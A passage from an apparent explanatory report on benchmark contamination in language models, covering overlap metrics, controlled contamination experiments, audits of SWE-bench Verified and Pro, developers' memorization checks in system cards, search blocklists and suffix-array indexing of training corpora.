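| Share of the question's 8-grams that match | 8 of 23, or 35% |
| Share of its words that lie in a matching 8-gram | 22 of 30, or 73% |
| Longest common subsequence | 28 of 30 words, or 93% |

Published rates also have different denominators. The Nemotron developers removed 0.09% of their post-training samples, but those samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, since a small part of a huge dataset can cover much more of a small test. Readers need the second figure to judge whether a score is sound, but developers who report only what they removed give just the first.

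The rate also depends on which benchmarks developers search for and which data they search. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon* is 0.026% of documents, about 65 times the rate in *FLUX*. But the K2-Horizon developers searched for 208 benchmarks, while the FLUX developers searched for nine. The K2-Horizon figure also comes from a set of reasoning examples for post-training, where test-like questions are much more common than in raw web text. The difference is therefore weak evidence of which developer had the cleaner data.

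Zhang and colleagues wrote a common script so that developers could measure overlap in the same way without revealing their data. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers had an incentive to adopt it. Without a common method, a developer can lower its reported overlap by choosing longer n-grams.

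## How much does contamination raise a score?

The number of points that contamination adds to a score depends on the overlap and on how much better the model does on the exposed questions than it would have done without seeing them:

inflation = share of questions exposed × gain in accuracy on those questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model trained on 20 of them. Without that exposure, it would have answered 12 of the 20 correctly (60%), but it now answers 18 correctly (90%). Its total score rises by 6 points (0.20 × 30), even though 20% of the questions were in its training data. If it also answers 60 of the other 80 questions correctly, it scores 78% instead of 72%.

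Dropping the 20 exposed questions would remove only half of the inflation. The model answers 60 of the remaining 80 correctly, or 75%, which is still 3 points too high because the exposed questions were harder than the rest.

In practice the 60% is unknown. Comparing exposed with unexposed questions is a poor way to estimate it, because the questions that people copy most may also be the easiest. Researchers isolate the effect of exposure by adding randomly chosen test questions to training data.

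### Pairs of models with and without the test

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models in pairs. Both models in a pair trained on the same web text, but one also trained on questions from several benchmarks, each inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times at random. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question in the training data raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones, and models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. The number of copies therefore matters mainly relative to the size of the corpus.

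Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on whole scores in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using the larger pair of models trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of which the contaminated model had seen, and compared its score with the clean model's. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Copies of each exposed question | WinoGrande | MMLU | PopQA |
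|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| 64 or 256 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 24.0 |

With one copy, the MMLU error was 1.8 points. WinoGrande offers only two choices per question, so guessing already gets about half of them right and a model has less to gain. PopQA asks for facts and gives no choices.

The difficulty of the exposed questions mattered even more than the number of copies. With 64 or 256 copies and the same overlap rate, the MMLU score was off by 0.5 points when the exposed questions were easy for the clean model and by 29.2 points when they were hard for it. The second figure is almost the maximum, since exposing 30% of the questions can add at most 30 points if only those questions benefit.

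Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their own training data by inserting some test questions at known rates. This shows how the model behaves on text it has seen, so the developer can estimate the probability p that a given question was exposed. Another model's results help estimate q, the probability that a clean model would have answered correctly. Each question then counts as:

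p × q + (1 − p) × y

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 counts as 0.46 points.

On MMLU, the correction reduced the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 at the highest dose when exposure was random. It halved the error to 15.4 points when the exposed questions were hard. But it made the error slightly worse after a single copy (2.3 instead of 1.8) and much worse when the exposed questions were easy (11.2 instead of 0.5). A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked could therefore make a nearly accurate score less accurate by correcting it. The experiment used only exact copies, and only a developer can insert the questions.

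### When the model has to write out a solution

Most of the tests in those experiments are multiple choice. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model must write a solution.

They trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on filtered web text, using 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set, including its solutions, into this text and removed an equal amount of web text to keep the total the same.

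With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models. They rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100% at the highest numbers of copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so even 100 copies is a very large amount, making up 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

The gains depended on the exact text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores returned to the uncontaminated level, which was at most 0.04% for the largest model. Models this small could barely do competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something reusable from the same solutions.

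#### The effect on loss

A single copy had a much clearer effect on the models' loss than on their scores. Loss measures how improbable a model finds the correct text, so lower is better. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve relating loss on the test solutions to training compute C:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks toward zero as compute grows, so E(R), the "irreducible error", is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies, which corresponds to raising the probability of a typical correct token from about 3% to 97%.

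Almost every contaminated model, including those trained on just one copy, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for training on the clean corpus with unlimited compute. But that limit is weak evidence about large models, because it comes from extending a curve fitted to five small models to infinite compute. One copy also hardly changed the number of problems solved, which determines the benchmark score.

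#### Further training

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some models on up to 16 times as much data, adding new web text but no more copies of the test set. Loss on the test solutions fell when there were few copies, as the models improved generally, but rose when there were many, because the new text diluted the test set. Extra training stopped helping at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model but at only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

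Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had similarly mixed effects. It lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. The researchers suggest that the heavily contaminated models were learning to solve problems but losing memorized solutions, which had reduced test loss by more. A lower benchmark score after fine-tuning therefore does not always mean that the model has become less capable.

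#### Temperature and solution length

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable one. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores for models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut them by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies.

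Long solutions are harder to reproduce from memory because the model can deviate from the memorized text at any token. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the largest model, trained with 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on 400-token solutions.

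The chance of a correct token isn't constant, however, because each memorized token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most models the loss on the t-th token followed e + A × t^(−α), where e is a floor. Adding up the losses gives the approximate chance of reproducing all T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−e(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

If e is above zero, the chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with its length. If e is near zero and α is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If e is near zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length with a fixed probability. Sampling at temperature T roughly divides α by T. A model with α = 0.8 therefore has an effective α of 1.6 at temperature 0.5, where the chance levels off, and 0.8 at temperature 1, where it approaches zero.

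The researchers call high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memorized answers from real ability. The experiment supports only the claim that high temperature disrupts memorized answers. None of the models could solve the problems without memorizing them, so the experiment cannot show how much the same randomness would affect real problem-solving.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a bug in a widely used evaluation library that made it score MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. The developers have since fixed it. A scoring error like this can distort a result more than most of the contamination doses the team tested.

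### Why early exposure fades

A model can lose the advantage of having seen a test question if it then trains on enough other text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, keeping 10,000 questions out of training for comparison. The table shows percent accuracy for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with the other questions scattered throughout the training data.

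| Model size | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest, even though the larger models had trained on proportionally more text. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, accuracy rose by 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest.

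Training for longer removed the effect. When the smallest model was trained on 15 times the standard amount of text, even 12 copies of each question scattered throughout made no measurable difference to its accuracy. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the standard amount. Every number of copies still raised accuracy after a further standard amount of clean text, but after five times that amount, the model no longer did better even on questions repeated 144 times.

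Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. They inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. The gain disappeared on two of the benchmarks and fell to about 2 points on each of the others. A version with about one-sixth as many parameters lost its gain after about one-sixth as many tokens, so the amount of new text required to remove the gain seems to grow in proportion to model size.

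One reason the advantage from contamination fades is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. It multiplies them by (1 − γλ), where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. If γλ is 0.00003, an update made 100,000 steps ago keeps about 5% of its original size. In experiments on the smallest model, the advantage faded faster than this calculation predicts.

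By the same calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume a decay setting for the Llama model and could not test it directly. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that Llama forgot questions in the other 90% of its data.

Exposure early in training had the least effect in two experiments. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted material only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized it. Material inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same material spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the largest effect for questions spread evenly through training. The two experiments packed the copies differently, so they don't settle whether late or evenly spread exposure has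 the larger effect.

Forgetting also depends on the later text being new. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage from contamination never disappeared. This matters for developers who repeat their best pages, as the Olmo team does. Contamination in post-training has even less chance to fade, because that stage comes last. Far less training followed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data than would have followed a test question in the first web pages.

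Even heavy training on test data at a late stage does not guarantee an outstanding score. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) continued training their French-English models on mixes that deliberately included benchmark test sets. The models had scored below similar models and became competitive, but even when test data made up 75% of the mix, they scored only moderately higher than their rivals. They also became competitive on benchmarks left out of that last stage, though the quality of their writing fell somewhat.

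### When unexposed questions benefit too

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that exposure helps only on the exposed questions. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned some Olmo 3 models on exact copies of half of a benchmark and others on semantic duplicates of that half, then evaluated them on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on a related benchmark used as a control.

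| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Exposed half | Unexposed half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
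| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the set of murder mysteries, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, the set of short programming tasks, exact copies helped mostly with the exposed tasks, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves. Paraphrases did little to raise ZebraLogic scores, and a more heavily altered version lowered them by almost 9 points. Training on text that was only similar in topic did not produce comparable gains on any of the three benchmarks. The ZebraLogic and MBPP results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies or duplicates of many of the items.

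The researchers then tested a more realistic level of contamination on MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 exposed mysteries. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with one trained only on ordinary examples.

| Model | Gain on exposed half | Gain on unexposed half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
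| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The researchers took the contamination rate from MBPP, so it is realistic for that benchmark but not for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Part of Olmo's gain on the unexposed half reflects a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy there fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

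The estimate of inflation depends on how it is measured. Olmo's score on the whole benchmark rose by about 14 points, the average of its gains on the two halves. Counting only the exposed half's gain would put the increase in the total score at 8.5 points. An evaluator who treated the unexposed half as clean would see only the 5.5-point difference between the halves and would attribute less than 3 points of the total score to contamination.

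If inflation means the whole difference contamination made, all 14 points count. But to improve on the unexposed mysteries, the model must have learned something about solving that sort of puzzle. Wei, Li and colleagues treat this spillover as ordinary generalization that needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization if it doesn't extend to related benchmarks, and argue that it makes scores misleading as evidence of general reasoning.

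Which description fits depends on what the score is meant to show, as with other practice on related problems. The higher MuSR score is evidence of better general reasoning only if the skill carries over to other tasks, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Olmo scored near chance on the MuSR control, so an unchanged score there is weak evidence either way, and the ZebraLogic control tests science rather than logic puzzles. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by nearly 12 points, which looks more like ordinary progress in programming.

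In their pretraining experiments, by contrast, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that exposure to some questions brought little or no gain on others, and some losses. Their models also failed to answer MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them. The results probably differ because they scattered bare questions and answers through billions of tokens, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues trained an already capable model on a concentrated set of worked solutions. Better solutions from a stronger model raised the MuSR scores further, so part of the gain may come from learning how to reason through such puzzles.

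### From overlap to a judgment about the score

Even a large overlap between training data and a test may raise a score only slightly. In the MMLU experiment, 30% overlap with many copies added only half a point when the exposed questions were easy. The possible gain is also small when the model would have done well without exposure. If it would have got 95% of the exposed questions right anyway, exposure to 20% of the test can add at most 1 point through those questions. The total gain in points cannot exceed the percentage of questions found to be exposed, provided that the search caught every reworded copy and exposure did not help the model on other questions.

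Contamination can change a ranking even when its average effect on scores is small. Suppose model A would score 73% and model B 72% on a clean test. If 5% of the questions were in B's training data and B does 30 points better on them, its score rises by 1.5 points and passes A's. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, and a single copy of each exposed question moved the MMLU score by about that much. The ranking might stay the same if every developer's corpus had the same leaks with the same effect, but developers use different data, filters and amounts of training.

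The size of the effect in leading models is uncertain. The models that these researchers deliberately contaminated had at most 24 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Leading models are probably much larger, which should make them memorize more from each copy, but they also train on far more text, which should reduce each copy's effect.

A lead of one point may also be chance. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 72% has a standard error of about 2 points. More questions of the same kind would shrink that error, but they would not reduce the inflation from contamination if the same share of them had leaked.

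## What do developers report about contamination of their own scores?

Zhang and colleagues checked how many developers had published enough information about train-test overlap by September 2024. They collected the papers, reports and web pages that gave benchmark results for the flagship models of 30 developers, and searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap".

Each model scored 1 or 0. A model with public training data scored 1, because anyone could measure the overlap. For any other model to score 1, the developer had to report overlap on the public benchmarks it used, in enough detail to be meaningful, and explain clearly how it measured that overlap. Removing benchmark material before training also counted, because it implied zero overlap. The researchers contacted every developer whose model scored 0, so that it could object or supply information they had missed.

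Nine models scored 1. Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2 did so because their training data was public, and GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence because their developers had published an overlap analysis or described their filtering. The paper's table lists 21 other models, although its text gives 23. Of these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to scoring 1, but its analysis left out too much of the method. Zhang and colleagues found no analysis for the remaining 20, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and IBM's Granite.

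This standard was easy to meet because the researchers did not judge the quality of a developer's method. GPT-4 met it, but they also cite GPT-4 as a warning. OpenAI had reported no contamination on Codeforces problems, but a later test found that GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten is a small sample and the newer problems may have been harder, but they would have to be much harder to explain a drop from 100% to 0%.

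Large companies seem to report overlap between their training data and benchmark test data less often now. None earned the point for reporting it in the 2025 transparency index, although OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had earned it in 2024 with earlier models. Stricter scoring may explain some of the decline. Nvidia, by contrast, scored 0 in 2024 but has since published the share of benchmark questions that matched its post-training data for Nemotron 3.5.

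### SWE-bench Verified and the gold patch

The best-documented case of contamination in leading models concerns SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and is based on a reported problem that a programmer has already fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. The programmer's fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution, but a model can pass with different code.

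The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon treated this set as a standard measure of programming ability.

A model can learn a gold patch from the project's public fixes and release notes, even if the model's developer removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

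OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company came to suspect contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task, taken from the website-building toolkit Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was perhaps introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2.

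OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its approach, rewrite the tested model's instructions and supply the first words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

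All three models reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI presents one example from each as strong contamination, but the examples are not equally convincing.

- Gemini received only a task ID. It wrote out details of the task description and both lines of the gold patch, which replaced `$` with `\Z` in Django's rule for valid usernames, and gave the correct line numbers. The ID contains no hint of any of this.
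- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which stated that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the same new condition as the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition earlier in the function, where it would wrongly reject some logins.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received an ID and the topic of a problem in Astropy, a library for astronomers. It quoted a comment and four lines of code almost perfectly. However, the gold patch deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that every model receives with the task. This is good evidence that Claude had memorized some of Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

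OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but gives no figure. The investigation therefore establishes that all three models had some exposure, but not how many points this added to their scores.

### Flawed tests

In a separate audit, OpenAI looked at 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

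- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had tests that imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not requested. One gold patch in a mathematics library fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
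- In 5.1%, there were other flaws.

These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A working fix fails if it uses any name other than `get_annotation`, so a model that memorized the name in training is more likely to pass.

They also make very high scores suspicious. By these figures, about 82 tasks are flawed, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. Even if that model solved every other task, it must have passed at least 62 of the 82. It may have remembered the required details or guessed them from each project's conventions, and the score alone cannot show which. Guessing is plausible because OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very capable model might solve some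 of them.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from memory.

It has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks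 that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

This second audit examined test quality rather than contamination. Because some of the broken tasks have tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix, the flaws can raise scores as well as lower them.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, has about four pages on contamination. Anthropic found signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a final patch containing the exact helper functions from the benchmark's reference solution.

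To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the model that wrote the patch had memorized the gold one. The Claude model looked for identical code where other solutions were possible, and for comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told it to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged long stretches of identical comments. Anthropic then dropped every problem on which any of the compared models looked suspicious, and rescored the models on the rest.

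With the cutoff at 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The last column below assumes that each lead narrowed by the full 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Smallest lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
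| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic also tried all the other cutoffs and found a substantial lead at each one. It concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and reports similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training corpus.

This is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence that its 93.9% score is free of contamination. The auditor compares text, so it could miss a model that had memorized how a problem was solved but wrote the solution differently. Anthropic gives no error rate for the auditor. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and added suspicious problems back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic acknowledges that this fits a model that had memorized some of the harder problems, and exposure raises a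 score most on those problems.

#### Charts, exams and web research

CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched its entire pretraining mix for CharXiv items with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs. Its image filter had worked well, but the text remained even though Anthropic had applied its usual rules for removing benchmark material.

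Anthropic then rewrote 100 CharXiv items by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that contamination probably added little to Mythos Preview's CharXiv score.

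A large contamination effect seems unlikely, because a model relying on memorized answers should have done worse on the new questions. But three models from different companies all improved, so the new questions may be slightly easier, which could hide a few points of inflation. With 100 items, a score near 86% also has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test with images from university exams, textbooks and quizzes. It found a large fraction of the images in its training data, mostly through textbooks, homework sites and collections of documents. Anthropic could not rewrite enough of the questions at equal difficulty, so it left the benchmark out of the card. Readers learned more about the benchmark from this disclosure than they would have from a score. Other developers' models may well have trained on the same textbooks.

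Anthropic believed that some BrowseComp answers had leaked into its training corpus but had no easy way to identify them. Mythos Preview scored 24.0% when run without web search or extended reasoning. Some of its answers were long and worked through the clues, which suggests that it deduced them from general knowledge. The score fell to 15.1% when only answers of up to 5,000 tokens were counted, and Anthropic considers this a better upper limit on memorization. Memorization probably inflated the full score of 86.9% by well under 15 points, since the model could have found many of the memorized answers by searching.

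### Later system cards

Anthropic did not keep up this level of reporting. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no contamination section. It reports 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Mythos 5, but for SWE-bench screening it refers readers to the April results and does not say whether Anthropic repeated the screening on the new models. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports the 96.0% but no memorization check. In September, Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified, about six months after OpenAI asked developers to do so.

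Anthropic's description of SWE-bench Pro changed over the same period. In its April card, Anthropic wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that the solutions were not publicly available, although the same card reports signs of memorization on it. In June and July, Anthropic described the leakage as "reduced" instead. The September card makes no such claim but still reports a score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

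The later cards do mention contamination for individual benchmarks. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the June 2026 problems from ArXivMath because the model's training data ended in May. Anthropic later could not rule out contamination on the same 49 problems for Mythos 5.1. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%, so a single leaked problem could account for the difference.

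### Blocklists for web search

Anthropic is more thorough about answers a model might look up during a test. The July card includes the full blocklists for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. The software converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes, and blocks the page if the address contains any pattern on the list.

The list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than 50 patterns. Some cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and the homework sites Course Hero and Studocu. Others cover a single paper, code repository, forum thread or social media post that discusses the questions. For BrowseComp, the software also blocks any page whose text contains "browsecomp", which catches copies at unlisted addresses.

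Both kinds of rule are imperfect. One pattern for Hugging Face is "hf.co", which also matches any unrelated ".com" site whose name ends in "hf". Blocking all of Hugging Face also removes useful pages, so the model may score slightly lower than it would with unrestricted web access. A forum post that copies a BrowseComp question without naming the benchmark, however, passes both checks. For Humanity's Last Exam, a second model also reviews the transcripts, which provides some protection against such misses.

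The lists also grow as people repost the questions. July's list for Humanity's Last Exam includes a paper from May 2026, so it cannot be the list Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April. The test may therefore be stricter for a new model than for its predecessor.

### What an outsider can rerun

Outsiders can repeat parts of these investigations, but they have to trust the developer for the parts that depend on the training corpus or on unpublished model outputs.

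| Claim | What an outsider can rerun | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Three models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified | The published prompts, while the models remain available | The unpublished conversations and the judges' ratings |
| Many SWE-bench Verified and Pro tasks are flawed | A new review of the public tasks and tests | The original reviewers' judgments |
| Memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench | A similar audit of patches from public models | Mythos Preview's patches, the auditor's ratings and the internal benchmarks |
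| Contamination added little to the CharXiv score | A new set of rewritten questions, on public models | The corpus search, Anthropic's 100 rewritten items and Mythos Preview's scores |
| Many MMMU-Pro images were in the training data | Nothing | The corpus search |
| Claude Opus 5 did not look up its answers to Humanity's Last Exam | A run with the published blocklist | The original transcripts and the second model's review |

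Outsiders can rerun a benchmark to check a reported score, but this doesn't detect contamination, because a model that memorized the answers will do just as well the second time. The check works only if they can reproduce the test conditions. Anthropic usually tests models at maximum effort, which lets them reason at the greatest length, with default sampling settings, and averages the results over five attempts.

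The harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools) and the time limit can each affect a score more than modest contamination does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82%, and 92.1% with corrected tasks and about four times as long to finish. In June, Anthropic changed harnesses because the old one had timed out 2.7 times as often at one effort level.

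When outsiders can match the test conditions, the results are often close. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark's maintainers measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic measured it at 83% with the same harness and effort level. On version 4.0, Anthropic reports 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, from 15 attempts per task. The public leaderboard, which uses five attempts, lists Opus 5 at 51.8% and Fable 5 at 44.5%.

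Some test conditions are not available to outsiders. Anthropic ran one set of BrowseComp tests on Opus 5 at an unreleased effort setting, while the comparison models ran at their maximum effort. Half the problems in one long-document test of Mythos Preview exceeded the public limit of 1 million tokens. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reported scores on that internal version.

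Safeguards can also change which model answers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5's safety filters interrupted 20.9% of the attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. The resulting score of 84.3% reflects what a customer would get, but it partly measures Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%.

A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic's own tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench matched Google's reported scores, but in April Anthropic struggled to reproduce the earlier results. Anthropic does not explain the change. The model runs on Google's servers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model, the service around it or the test setup was responsible.

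## What can outsiders check when the training data are public?

An auditor who can download a training corpus can search it for a test question, but the corpus is too large to scan for every query. DCLM, for example, contains 16.7 terabytes of text, and a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes a second would need almost four hours to scan it. Developers who decontaminate their data can index the test questions and scan the corpus once, but outsiders search for different questions at different times, so they need an index of the corpus itself.

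### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built a search engine called infini-gram around a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The word "banana" has six, and the software sorts them alphabetically:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 5 |
| 1 | ana | 3 |
| 2 | anana | 1 |
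| 3 | banana | 0 |
| 4 | na | 4 |
| 5 | nana | 2 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Each occurrence of "ana" in the word begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. The software finds the first and last of them by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step. Here they are at ranks 1 and 2, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1.

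A lookup in a corpus of trillions of tokens takes about 80 disk reads, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). Doubling the corpus adds only one step to the search. *Infini-gram* reports that counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has one token or a thousand.

The index is large, however. It stores each token in two bytes and a pointer to it in five, so RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens need about 10 terabytes. Building that index took two days on one machine with 128 processor cores.

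### A smaller index for more text

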